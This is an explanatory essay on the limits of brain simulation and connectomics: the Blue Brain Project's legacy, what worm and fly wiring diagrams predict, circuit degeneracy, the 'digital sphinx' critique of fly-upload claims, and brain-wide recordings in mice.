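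The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* lists what the project counts as success, mainly software that can build models of mouse brain tissue semi-automatically. The software has more than 18 million lines of code. It can model the whole brain, with less detail in poorly studied areas, and its models represent an average mouse rather than any individual. According to the project, an independent non-profit foundation has offered "virtual labs" since 2025, where researchers can build and simulate their own tissue models.

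### Why was there no simulated human brain, and no theory?

A shortage of data is enough to explain why nobody simulated a human brain cell by cell. Critics said in 2014 that the field needed more basic research before simulation would be useful (Science|Business, *Brainstorm*). The rat block supports them, because its builders had to guess most of the synaptic strengths even though it was based on one of the best-studied pieces of cortex in any animal. Computing power was also an obstacle. Pipa and colleagues think there is now enough information to build large models, but that simulating them at the level of cells takes more computing power than most researchers have.

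Missing data doesn't explain the lack of a conceptual breakthrough very well, since Hodgkin and Huxley needed only 19 axons and the dopamine theory came from recordings of one neuron at a time.

It is harder to show that the project suffered from lacking a theory of how much detail to include, but there are signs that it did. Blue Brain classified neurons by their position, shape and firing because it lacked enough data on other properties, such as which genes they use. That was a practical choice, and it leaves open whether firing patterns matter more than genes. The models closest to helping patients left out individual neurons altogether. The epilepsy researchers could do this because they had a definite question, where the seizures start, and could compare the model's estimate with the results of surgery. Nobody has tested the value of such a theory directly by having two teams model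 the same tissue for the same purpose, one with a theory of what to leave out and one without.

Hansel's complaint about the lack of a testable question has better support. The mediators asked for concrete, achievable objectives, which suggests that the project didn't have them. It did adopt 15 numerical targets and exceeded nine, but the ones Pipa and colleagues highlight count institutions that used EBRAINS or gave it data. A project can meet targets like these without learning anything about how a brain works. Individual studies could still be testable, as the calcium experiment was, but the project lacked a result that would have shown whether its whole approach was right or wrong.

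Bad governance drove out the researchers who studied cognition, set much of the field against the project and used up its first two years. Pipa and colleagues say some hostility never went away. But the project ran for eight more years after its executive committee was dissolved, and Frégnac and Wolf were still disappointed when it ended.

Blue Brain had the same founder as the Human Brain Project and much the same method, but it kept one director for two decades, had steady Swiss funding and worked on an animal whose brain is far smaller and easier to study. By its own account, it overcame most of the obstacles to building simulated tissue. Its list of achievements includes ways to generate neurons, connect them and run experiments on them, but no principle that explains what the cortex computes.

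## How much does a wiring diagram explain?

Blue Brain's builders had to guess where most of the synapses in their block of cortex went. A connectome replaces such guesses with a map of the synapses in a real animal. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, and Sebastian Seung and his colleagues in the FlyWire Consortium completed one for a female fruit fly in 2023. These maps rule out many possible circuits and help researchers choose experiments. But researchers can use them to predict neurons' activity well only by adding information the maps lack, such as which synapses are inhibitory or what task the circuit performs.

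Seung and the vision scientist Anthony Movshon debated the value of connectomes at Columbia University in 2012. Seung argued that a map of every connection could reveal the brain's computations. Movshon countered that even a complete map wouldn't explain how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour, as The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts. A year later Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, and Eve Marder, who studies crabs and lobsters, published a commentary asking what researchers would need to know besides the connections. They already had some evidence, because biologists had mapped circuits in both kinds of animal long before.

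### How researchers make a connectome

Researchers preserve the tissue and stain it with heavy metals, which make cell membranes look dark under an electron microscope. They cut the tissue into slices 40 nanometres thick and image each one, so a millimetre of brain gives 25,000 images. Software lines up the images, finds the outline of each cell and matches it with an outline in the next image to reconstruct each neuron in three dimensions.

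People then correct the result, because a small error can have large effects. If the software loses track of an axon at a damaged slice, the neuron's record lacks every synapse beyond that point. If it mistakenly joins two neighbouring axons, the record includes connections that don't exist.

A chemical synapse has a cluster of transmitter-filled sacs on the sending side, so the images show which way the signal goes. Researchers count the synapses from each neuron to every other and enter the counts in a table. The fly has about 139,000 neurons, so its table has about 19 billion entries. Most are zero, because most pairs of neurons don't touch.

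The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but mapping their connections accurately took decades. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), Varshney, Chen and colleagues judged the published wiring diagrams to be still inaccurate and incomplete 25 years after the first one appeared.

### What the map leaves out

The images don't reliably show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly. Suppose neuron A excites neuron C directly with a strength of 0.3, and also affects it through neuron B. A excites B with a strength of 0.5, and B inhibits C with a strength of 0.8. If the effects add up, activating A changes C by 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8, or −0.1. With the same wiring diagram, the change would be +0.7 if B's synapse onto C were excitatory, or +0.1 if it were inhibitory but half as strong.

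In a larger network, signals can take many routes. If the effects are linear and the connections are weak enough for the sum to settle, then:

total effects = W + W² + W³ + …

Here W is the table of direct connections, with their signs and strengths. W² gives the effects that pass through one intermediate neuron, W³ those that pass through two, and so on. One wrong sign in W therefore changes the predicted effects on many other neurons.

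Fly connectomes also omit electrical synapses, channels that let current flow directly from one cell into another. Marder told The Transmitter that anyone who looks only at chemical synapses will miss many parallel pathways. The worm's connectome does include electrical synapses. A sensory neuron called ADL drives the worm away from a pheromone through its chemical synapses, but its electrical synapses encourage the worm to gather with others. Someone who saw both sets of connections couldn't tell from the wiring alone which behaviour to expect.

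Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. Images of synapses don't show where they go. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of these "wireless" connections, inferred from which neurons make each peptide and which have a matching receptor. In this map, the worm's neurons have more neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones on average.

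Finally, synapses change as animals learn. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that this kind of change "is what makes a brain a brain". A connectome records one moment in the life of one animal, so it doesn't show these changes.

### What the worm's map predicted

Biologists used the worm's wiring diagram to find the neurons that make it speed up when something touches its tail. They killed candidate neurons with a laser and found that the response depends on a pair of sensory neurons called PLM. These make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the response. PLM and PVC share just two electrical and two chemical synapses. The diagram made the search much shorter, but the biologists would have picked the wrong neurons if they had chosen the connections with the most synapses.

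In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared the map with signals throughout the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a laser, glow when active and carry coloured labels that identify each cell. They held each worm still but awake, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for half a second or less, and filmed the others. By combining data from 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

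In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Pairs joined directly by a synapse were more likely to show this effect, and it became less likely the more synapses a signal had to cross to get from one neuron to the other. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

A fair comparison has to include indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took each connection's strength from its synapse count and its sign from gene expression. They scored the simulation with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every pair the average response. The score was below 0. Agreement improved but remained poor when they fitted the strengths and signs to the data.

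Neuropeptides explain part of the gap. A neuron called RID has few, weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that it doesn't directly connect to. All three have receptors for RID's peptides, and they responded weakly or not at all in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in ordinary worms but not in the mutants.

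The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second instead of the normal 0.15, so their signals may not be typical. The simulation could also have failed because of its assumptions about how neurons respond, rather than the map.

*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024, published in PRX Life in 2025) tests whether the two networks at least have the same overall organisation. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues sorted the 188 neurons in the head into communities with similar connections, first by wiring and then by the responses in the atlas. They found 20 communities by wiring and six by responses. The two groupings had a similarity score of 0.105, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The one clear match was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous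 system.

The best-connected neurons, or hubs, also differed between the two networks. Only AVEL and AVER, a pair that helps the worm move backwards, were hubs in both. This comparison is less secure because neurons that Randi's group measured more often tended to have more connections in the atlas. Dvali and colleagues argue that this doesn't account for the hubs. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites recordings in which the wiring diagram's hubs were strongly linked to correlations in activity across the brain, and in which inhibiting several of them disrupted those correlations. A neuron might help coordinate spontaneous activity without having much effect when a laser activates it alone.

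### Recordings can fill in the map

The same Princeton laboratory, led by Andrew Leifer, also produced the best evidence that the worm's wiring matters. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a 2024 preprint, Matthew Creamer, Leifer and colleagues built a simple linear model that allows connections only where the real worm has synapses. They fitted the strength of each connection to part of the atlas data, then tested the model on worms left out of the fitting.

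The model's predictions correlated with the worms' responses 92% as strongly as responses in one group of worms correlated with those in another. If the correlation between groups were 0.5, for example, the correlation between the model and the worms would be 0.46. The model also predicted responses in neurons with no direct connection to the stimulated cell by passing signals across several synapses.

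A model with many adjustable strengths might fit the data whatever its wiring, so the researchers also trained models with the same number of connections in shuffled positions. These did much worse. Adding connections that the real worm lacks didn't improve the predictions. These results suggest that most of the signals in the atlas travel along synapses, and that the 2023 simulation failed mainly because of how it filled in details missing from the wiring diagram. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Creamer said that neuropeptides may still be crucial for particular pairs of neurons. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, added that the model doesn't reveal which routes the signals take, so researchers still need to test individual circuits.

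Beiran's *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* gives a theoretical reason to expect this result. If researchers know a network's connectome, they can record a few of its neurons and predict the activity of the others much better than chance. The same method fails without the connectome. The number of neurons they need to record depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the network's size.

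Good predictions of this kind don't show what the neurons are for. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) notes that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown.

### Different circuits, same rhythm

Even a precise measurement of every connection in one animal might not apply to another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed why with a model of the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-phase pattern that moves part of a lobster's stomach. In each cycle, a group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst and inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the burst ends, both rebound and fire, LP first and PY slightly later, and then the pacemakers fire again.

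The model has one cell for each of the three groups and seven synapses between them. Prinz and colleagues chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mix of ion channels. Four synapses could each take five strengths and the other three could each take six, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell's voltage. They simulated all 5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³, or 20,250,000, possible circuits.

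| Result | Number of circuits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All circuits simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| The three cells fire bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measurements of the rhythm fall within the range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The successful circuits were very different from each other. All 150 combinations of cells could produce a realistic rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, the synapses and ion channels that Prinz and colleagues compared all differed by at least a factor of three. Conversely, circuits with the same synaptic strengths could produce very different rhythms if their cells had different ion channels.

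This is called degeneracy, which means that different internal parameters or structures produce the same behaviour. The parameters still have to combine in the right way, and almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test. Suppose a behaviour requires two strengths whose product is 16. One animal might have strengths of 2 and 8 and another 8 and 2, and both would behave normally. A researcher who averaged them would get 5 and 5, whose product is 25, and would build a model that doesn't work.

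Because of degeneracy, knowing which neurons connect isn't enough to predict the rhythm they will produce. It is also impossible to work out the connection strengths from the rhythm alone, so a model that reproduces an animal's behaviour may have the wrong parameters.

How much real animals vary is less certain. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether nervous systems are built with such different parameters. Prinz and colleagues did cite measurements in which ion channels in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals, but acknowledged that a real circuit has to keep working when neuromodulators change its properties, which could rule out many of their solutions.

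Later work on the same circuit makes the missing information look even more important. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 degenerate models and reports that the rhythm is more sensitive to changes in the cells' own ion channels, which a connectome doesn't show, than to changes in the synapses it maps.

### What the fly's map predicted

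The fly's brain, with 139,000 neurons, is a much harder test than the lobster's stomach. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues point out that the wiring diagram shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. They propose estimating the strength of these effects by stimulating neurons at random and measuring the responses.

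Some simulations already work well with less information. To model taste, researchers combined the fly's connectome with predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter, which suggested whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. Simulated sugar activated neurons known to help move the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the researchers silenced those neurons in living flies, the flies no longer extended the proboscis in response to sugar. This is strong evidence because the researchers intervened in the animal instead of only comparing the model with past recordings. However, John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter that most published models had made predictions about simple functions that recordings had already explained.

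To model vision, researchers have had to add more to the wiring diagram. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built 50 models of the fly's visual motion pathway from a connectome. They didn't know the electrical properties of the neurons or the strengths of the synapses, so they set those values by training each model to detect motion. Many different values might let a model detect motion, so it was important to check whether the 50 models agreed with each other and with real flies.

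Across all 50 models, the simulated activity matched almost everything that 26 earlier studies had found in living flies. The models correctly picked out T4 and T5, the cells known to detect the direction of motion. They also suggested that some other cells compute motion, which researchers had not yet tested in flies. These results depend heavily on both the wiring and the assumption about the task, and the modellers knew in advance that this pathway handles motion.

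Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford found more errors in the predictions of connectome-based models when they recorded from cells in the medulla, a part of the fly's visual system with at least 100 types of neuron. The models were often right about simple properties, such as whether a cell responds more to light or dark spots. But many models assume that a neuron with wide branches responds to a wide area of the scene, and the recordings didn't show this. Cell types that shared some of their wiring, such as input from the same cell type, didn't necessarily respond alike.

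Clandinin compared the simulations to a pointillist painting, which makes sense from a distance but not dot by dot. The results are compatible with those of Lappalainen's group, which studied a pathway whose function was already known and used that knowledge to train its model. Someone trying to discover an unfamiliar cell's function from its connections doesn't have that knowledge.

Benjamin Cowley, who models fly courtship at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match behaviour or recordings. Because the map comes from one fly, copying it exactly might also hide the general principles that other flies share.

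### A second fly and a piece of mouse cortex

Comparing maps can show which parts of the wiring vary. In 2025 Stuart Berg and colleagues published the complete connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. They found that less than 5% of the male's neurons belong to types that are specific to males or differ between the sexes. Male and female flies behave very differently in courtship, so this comparison narrows down where to look for the cause, but it doesn't show what each of those neurons contributes.

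The MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex after recording from many of its neurons, and researchers have since trained a model on the recordings to predict neural responses. In one MICrONS study, researchers traced more than 70,000 synapses among 1,188 excitatory and 164 inhibitory neurons and found that different types of inhibitory cell tend to connect with different types of excitatory cell. The rules for placing synapses in the Blue Brain simulation would by themselves produce only the preferences that come from the cells' shapes. The mouse map therefore corrects the kind of guess that simulation depended on, but it doesn't show what the cortex gains from this arrangement.

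### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems presented a simulated fly that produced several lifelike behaviours, and the company's representatives called the work "brain uploading". A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), a paper that responds to such claims, said the company released no scientific paper or code with the announcement. Without these, outsiders couldn't check how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring rather than other parts of the system.

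There was also reason to doubt that anyone had enough data for an upload. Bingni Brunton, Tuthill and their colleagues point out that researchers have not identified many of the thousands of sensory and motor neurons in the fly's connectome. Researchers also don't fully know how a motor neuron's command becomes a force on a leg, or how sensors in the body turn movement into signals. Modellers often fill these gaps with an artificial network and train it until the body moves correctly.

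To show what can go wrong, Brunton and colleagues built a nonsensical animal with the brain of a worm and the body of a fly. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, using synapse counts to set the strengths of the connections and neurotransmitters to set their signs. They then randomly connected 148 sensors, which tracked the positions and movements of the fly's body parts, to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A decoder, which was an artificial neural network, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 joints in the fly's six legs.

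Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder and left the worm's connections unchanged. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries variations and keeps those that raise its score. The score depended on how closely the body's joints followed those of real walking flies. After training, the body walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose the activity of two worm neurons rises and falls as sin t and cos t. A decoder can combine them into the same rhythm with any shift in timing, φ, because:

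sin(t + φ) = cos φ × sin t + sin φ × cos t

The weights are −1 and 0 for a leg that must move half a cycle out of step with the first neuron, and 0 and 1 for a leg a quarter of a cycle ahead of it. Training can find suitable weights for each joint wherever the two rhythms come from. In the actual model, the worm neurons' activity was cyclic because the walking body kept sending them cyclic signals.

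The experiment shows that a simulation can contain a real connectome and make a body move like an animal's without capturing how that animal's brain works. The digital sphinx does both, and flies certainly don't walk using a worm's nervous system. Lifelike movement alone therefore doesn't show that Eon's fly is an upload. But the experiment doesn't show that Eon's model was wrong, since Brunton and colleagues had no published method to reproduce and chose their own design.

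It also doesn't show that wiring is irrelevant to behaviour. Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. One of them suspected that a task such as visual navigation would be harder to train. Brunton and colleagues think virtual animals could become useful if modellers connect the brain to the body correctly and test their predictions in experiments.

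The same reviewer asked how anyone would recognise a meaningless model if it had a fly's brain in the middle and nobody knew beforehand that it was wrong. Two of the earlier studies suggest an answer. Creamer's group shuffled the worm's connections and checked that the predictions got worse. The taste researchers silenced the neurons they had identified by simulation and checked that living flies stopped responding to sugar. Nobody can run the second test on the digital sphinx, because no living fly has a worm's neurons to silence.

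## What has recording from many neurons at once revealed?

Physiologists can now record from thousands of neurons at once, which provides the activity data that a connectome lacks. They have surveyed most of the mouse brain during a single task by pooling recordings from many animals, and found signals about choices, rewards and movement in many more areas than earlier, narrower studies had covered. They also found that the visual cortex's responses to pictures vary in far too many ways for a few underlying signals to describe. These results have ruled out some simple theories of how brains make decisions, but haven't yet led to a detailed replacement.

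### From one electrode to a thousand neurons

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s, according to Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*. A later analysis, described in *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), estimates a doubling time of 4.5 to 5.6 years. Arrays of fine wires had at most a few dozen wires (*Multiregion neuronal activity*). By 2013, the larger arrays could record about 250 neurons (*Physical principles for scalable neural recording*).

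Neuropixels probes, which appeared a few years later, are thin silicon needles with recording sites along their length. The first version has 960 sites and can record from 384 of them at a time, covering about 4 millimetres, so one probe can sample several brain areas. Version 2.0 has more than 5,000 sites on four needles, but still records from only 384 at once. Its main advantage is stability, and The Transmitter's *Mini probe records neuronal activity in mouse brain over months* describes tests in which 20 of 21 mice and rats gave usable recordings for at least eight weeks. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that records from 1,536 sites at once, four times as many as before. With two of these probes in a mouse, the researchers recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session.

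Calcium imaging records more cells at once, but more slowly. By 2013, researchers could image about 100,000 neurons in a transparent larval zebrafish once every 1.25 seconds. In mice, they have imaged more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex three times a second. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, mentions reports of a million neurons imaged at once. These speeds are too slow to show the order in which neurons fire.

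In the United States, much of the money for such tools came from the BRAIN Initiative, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began funding in 2014. In *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*, three NIH officials, Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz (2018), described its "singular focus" as understanding brain circuits by developing and applying new neurotechnologies. Theory was also one of its seven official priorities. In *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, Bader, Bingham and colleagues (2025) report that the initiative's circuits programmes spent about $1 billion between 2014 and 2023. Of this, $65 million, or 7%, went to a programme for new theories, models and mathematical methods. That figure understates the support for theory, because every circuits grant had to include quantitative methods. But the theory programme's most popular products include software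 for processing calcium images, which helps people handle data and isn't strictly a theory.

### One task in twelve laboratories

Laboratories usually record from different brain areas, in animals doing different tasks, and analyse the results in different ways. If one laboratory finds decision signals in the frontal cortex and another finds them in the midbrain, nobody can tell whether the discrepancy comes from the brains or the methods. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) set out in 2017 to solve this problem by having many groups use the same task. Its founders included Peter Dayan and Zachary Mainen, who had both signed the open letter against the Human Brain Project.

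In the IBL task, a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse turns a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. It gets a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second delay for a wrong one. The contrast of the patch varies from 100% down to zero, where the patch is invisible and the mouse must guess. The mouse can still guess better than chance, because the patch appears on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials before the more likely side switches without warning. Trained mice chose correctly on 81% of all trials and on 59% of trials with an invisible patch.

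*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The researchers inserted Neuropixels probes 699 times, following a grid instead of targeting areas that seemed promising. The probes reached 279 areas, which make up 95% of the mouse brain by volume, according to UCLA Health's *Complete brain activity map revealed*. After strict quality checks, the recordings yielded 75,708 well-isolated neurons. The paper's headline figure of 621,733 neurons is higher because it counts every group of spikes that the software attributed to one source, including some that mix several cells.

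In the companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for the mouse's prior expectation, which is its estimate, before the patch appears, of which side it will appear on. The table combines results from both papers. Some results count single neurons, and others count areas from which a statistical model could decode (work out) the variable.

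| What the researchers looked for | When | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appears | 0.5% of neurons |
| Choice of left or right | Last 100 ms before the wheel moves | 4% of neurons |
| Reward or error | First 200 ms after feedback | Nearly every area |
| Speed of the wheel | From 200 ms before movement to 1 second after it starts | 163 of 201 areas |
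| Prior expectation | Between trials | 73 of 242 areas |

Signals about the patch reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex (V1) after 42, as expected from textbook accounts. In parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, they appeared after 100 to 120 milliseconds and built up gradually instead of fading. Choice signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and relatively weak in many areas of the cortex. Most research on such decisions had focused on the cortex, the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and the midbrain. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out models in which only a few brain systems handle a behaviour like this one.

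The prior was also surprisingly widespread. It appeared in V1 and even in the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eyes to the cortex. When Findling and colleagues added calcium imaging and a stricter statistical correction, they still found the prior in 58 areas. On trials with nothing to see, the decoded prior predicted which way the mouse would turn the wheel. Mice seemed to base their expectation on their own last five or six choices instead of on where the patch had appeared. This strategy is slightly worse than the best possible one, but much simpler.

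Theorists had disagreed about where the brain combines prior expectations with evidence. If it combines them only just before acting, the prior should appear only in late, decision-making areas. If many areas continually exchange estimates and revise them together, the prior should also appear in early sensory areas. Findling and colleagues favour the second theory, and their maps fit it better. But their method can't show that the primary visual cortex (V1) uses the prior to interpret what the mouse sees.

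### Why decoding isn't evidence of use

To decode a variable, researchers find a weighted sum of neurons' spike counts that predicts it on some trials, then test the same weights on other trials. If the weights predict the variable there too, the activity contains information about it. The brain may not use that information, just as a car doesn't use the engine noise that lets a passenger judge its speed.

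Variables in a task are also correlated with each other. Suppose a brain area reflects only the mouse's choice, and does so perfectly. Since the mouse is right 81% of the time, decoding its choice from that area would also identify the side of the patch with 81% accuracy. To avoid this problem, Meshulam and colleagues also tested single neurons by comparing only trials with the same choice and the same kind of block. This test found visual signals in fewer areas than decoding did, but still found some in the hindbrain.

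Body movements cause similar confusion. Reward signals had a rhythm of about 10 cycles a second that closely followed the mouse's licking, and Meshulam and colleagues think licking probably explains more of the activity than reward does. Findling and colleagues could decode the prior from videos of the mouse's body in 38% of sessions, perhaps because mice lean towards the side they expect. After they subtracted the part of the prior that the video could predict, neurons still carried information about the rest. Postures that the cameras missed could still contribute to that result.

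A less obvious problem is that two slow changes can line up by chance. A probe can drift through the tissue over an hour, and the favoured side also changes slowly. The researchers therefore generated sequences of blocks that the mouse had never experienced, tried to decode those, and counted a result only if they could decode the real sequence better.

None of these controls can show that the brain uses a signal. Researchers have to intervene to establish that. Meshulam and colleagues cite several studies in which silencing an area with decision-related signals barely changed behaviour. Silencing can also mislead, because an animal may cope without one area if another can do the same job.

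Brain areas can do different things even when signals are widespread. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) trained mice to judge the pitch of sounds. They could selectively decode the sound from the auditory cortex and the choice from the secondary motor cortex, which suggests that some steps of the decision are local.

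### Movement signals in the visual cortex

Some of the most unexpected results concern the animal's own movements, which are correlated with neural activity across much of the brain. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* used a large set of recordings from mice that were passively looking at images. The mice occasionally fidgeted, and when one did, 47% of neurons across the visual cortex changed their activity. The paper also cites earlier work in which movements unrelated to the task explained activity across the brain better than the task did. In the IBL data, more than half the neurons in most areas were correlated with the movement of the nose, paws, pupil or tongue.

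Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Part of this variation now looks like information about what the body is doing, though modellers had usually treated it as noise. A model of V1 that takes only an image as input will therefore miss part of the activity, however well it explains vision. The fidget study found that these movement signals didn't alter the neurons' visual responses, so a theory such as efficient coding could still be right about the visual part.

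### How many dimensions does the activity have?

Ten thousand neurons could in principle produce ten thousand independent signals. If the neurons' activity tends to rise and fall together, far fewer signals may be enough to describe it, and finding those signals is called dimensionality reduction. The standard method, principal components analysis, treats each moment of activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The first component is the direction in which the points spread out most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. The variance along each component is an eigenvalue, λ, of the table of covariances between neurons.

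The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into a single number:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Suppose two neurons each have activity with a variance of 1. If they are independent, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, and the ratio is 4/2, or 2. If they always rise and fall together, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the ratio is 4/4, or 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the ratio is 4/3.28, or about 1.2.

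Gao and Ganguli's *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (2015) lists recordings from many brain areas, in animals from insects to monkeys, in which a few components captured most of the variance. Some researchers went further and argued that the visual cortex itself reduces what the eyes see to a few important dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* describes and challenges this view.

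In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues examined how many dimensions the mouse's visual cortex uses. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in V1 while mice saw 2,800 natural images, and measured only the variance that recurred when an image was repeated. This variance was spread over many principal components. The nth component's variance was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the hundredth had about a hundredth of the variance of the first. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a similar decline in monkeys, though with only 166 neurons.

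This result refined the idea of efficient coding. A code that removed all redundancy would spread its variance evenly, so 1,000 components would have a participation ratio of 1,000. When the variance declines as 1/n, the ratio is only about 34. A much slower decline would let fine details dominate the response, so that a tiny change in the image could change it completely, while a much faster decline would make the neurons mostly repeat each other. *The fractal brain* describes the measured code as a compromise between efficiency and robustness, and notes that the decline doesn't simply copy the statistics of the images. Theorists can now try to explain the rate of decline, which could not have been measured from a single neuron's tuning curve.

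### When more neurons add nothing

Gao and Ganguli proposed that all the earlier low-dimensional results arose because the tasks were simple. Neural activity usually changes smoothly as a stimulus or movement changes, so an experiment can produce only a limited number of clearly different activity patterns. They call a measure of this number the neuronal task complexity.

Suppose a monkey reaches in any direction and the activity pattern changes substantially with every 90 degrees, giving about four different patterns around the circle. If each reach lasts 600 milliseconds and the pattern changes substantially every 200, each direction has about three stages, for roughly 12 patterns in all. The average activity then can't have many more than 12 dimensions, whether the researchers record 100 neurons or a million. To get more dimensions, they have to give the monkey a more complicated task.

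The same theory predicts that researchers need surprisingly few neurons to recover the overall shape of the activity, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. Raising the complexity from 12 to 144 doubles the logarithm, so researchers need twice as many neurons instead of 12 times as many, if the number of task variables and the accuracy stay the same. Gao and Ganguli report that recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making simple reaches agree with both predictions.

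Later work on Stringer's data also fits Gao and Ganguli's argument. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* estimated that the same neurons' responses had about 150 dimensions for all 2,800 images but only about 15 for a random 32 of them. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since the average responses to 32 images can't vary in more than 31 dimensions, but this is much the same limit that Gao and Ganguli had in mind.

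Extra neurons do help when researchers can't average over repeated trials, as happens when an animal behaves freely and rarely does the same thing twice. For activity that lies in K dimensions, Gao and Ganguli found that a rough condition for success is:

signal-to-noise ratio × √(neurons × stimuli) > K

The number of neurons and the number of stimuli must also each exceed K. If K is 20 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2, the product of neurons and stimuli must exceed 10,000. Slightly more than 100 of each would be enough, as would 50 neurons and slightly more than 200 stimuli. These requirements hardly depend on the total number of neurons in the brain.

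The logarithmic rule assumes that every dimension of the activity is spread over many neurons, which is doubtful for rare signals. If the 0.5% of neurons that responded to the side of the patch in the IBL task were scattered evenly through the brain, a recording of 100 neurons would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The bound also covers only activity that follows the task, and fidgets and other movements can add dimensions the experimenter didn't plan.

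### What the large recordings were good for

Large recordings make it easier to check results. The IBL placed a probe at one common location in every mouse, and at least two laboratories repeated each of the other insertions. A difference between two areas in the map is therefore unlikely to come from one group's surgery or software. By recording on a grid, the IBL also found choice signals in parts of the hindbrain where few people studying decisions would have looked.

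Recording areas simultaneously shows how activity in one relates to activity in another at the same moment, which pooling data from different animals can't. The IBL used at most two probes at a time, so its map provides relatively little of this information. Chang and colleagues compared one session using all eight needles of their two probes with four simulated sessions using two needles each. They found more statistical links between neurons in the single session, because the smaller sessions never recorded many of the pairs together. Their mice licked at a moving water spout, and when the spout unexpectedly went backwards, the change showed up in the motor cortex before the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that other studies had credited with correcting movements like these. The order suggests that the cortex leads in this task, but an intervention would have to confirm it.

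Neither kind of recording identified the algorithm that the mouse's brain uses to decide. Meshulam and colleagues couldn't tell whether the areas with choice signals make different contributions, and most of the variation in single neurons' activity remained unexplained. More elaborate analysis may help, and researchers already train artificial networks to predict recordings like these. Dimensionality reduction is a limited shortcut because it produces a summary of almost any data, including measurements from a computer chip.

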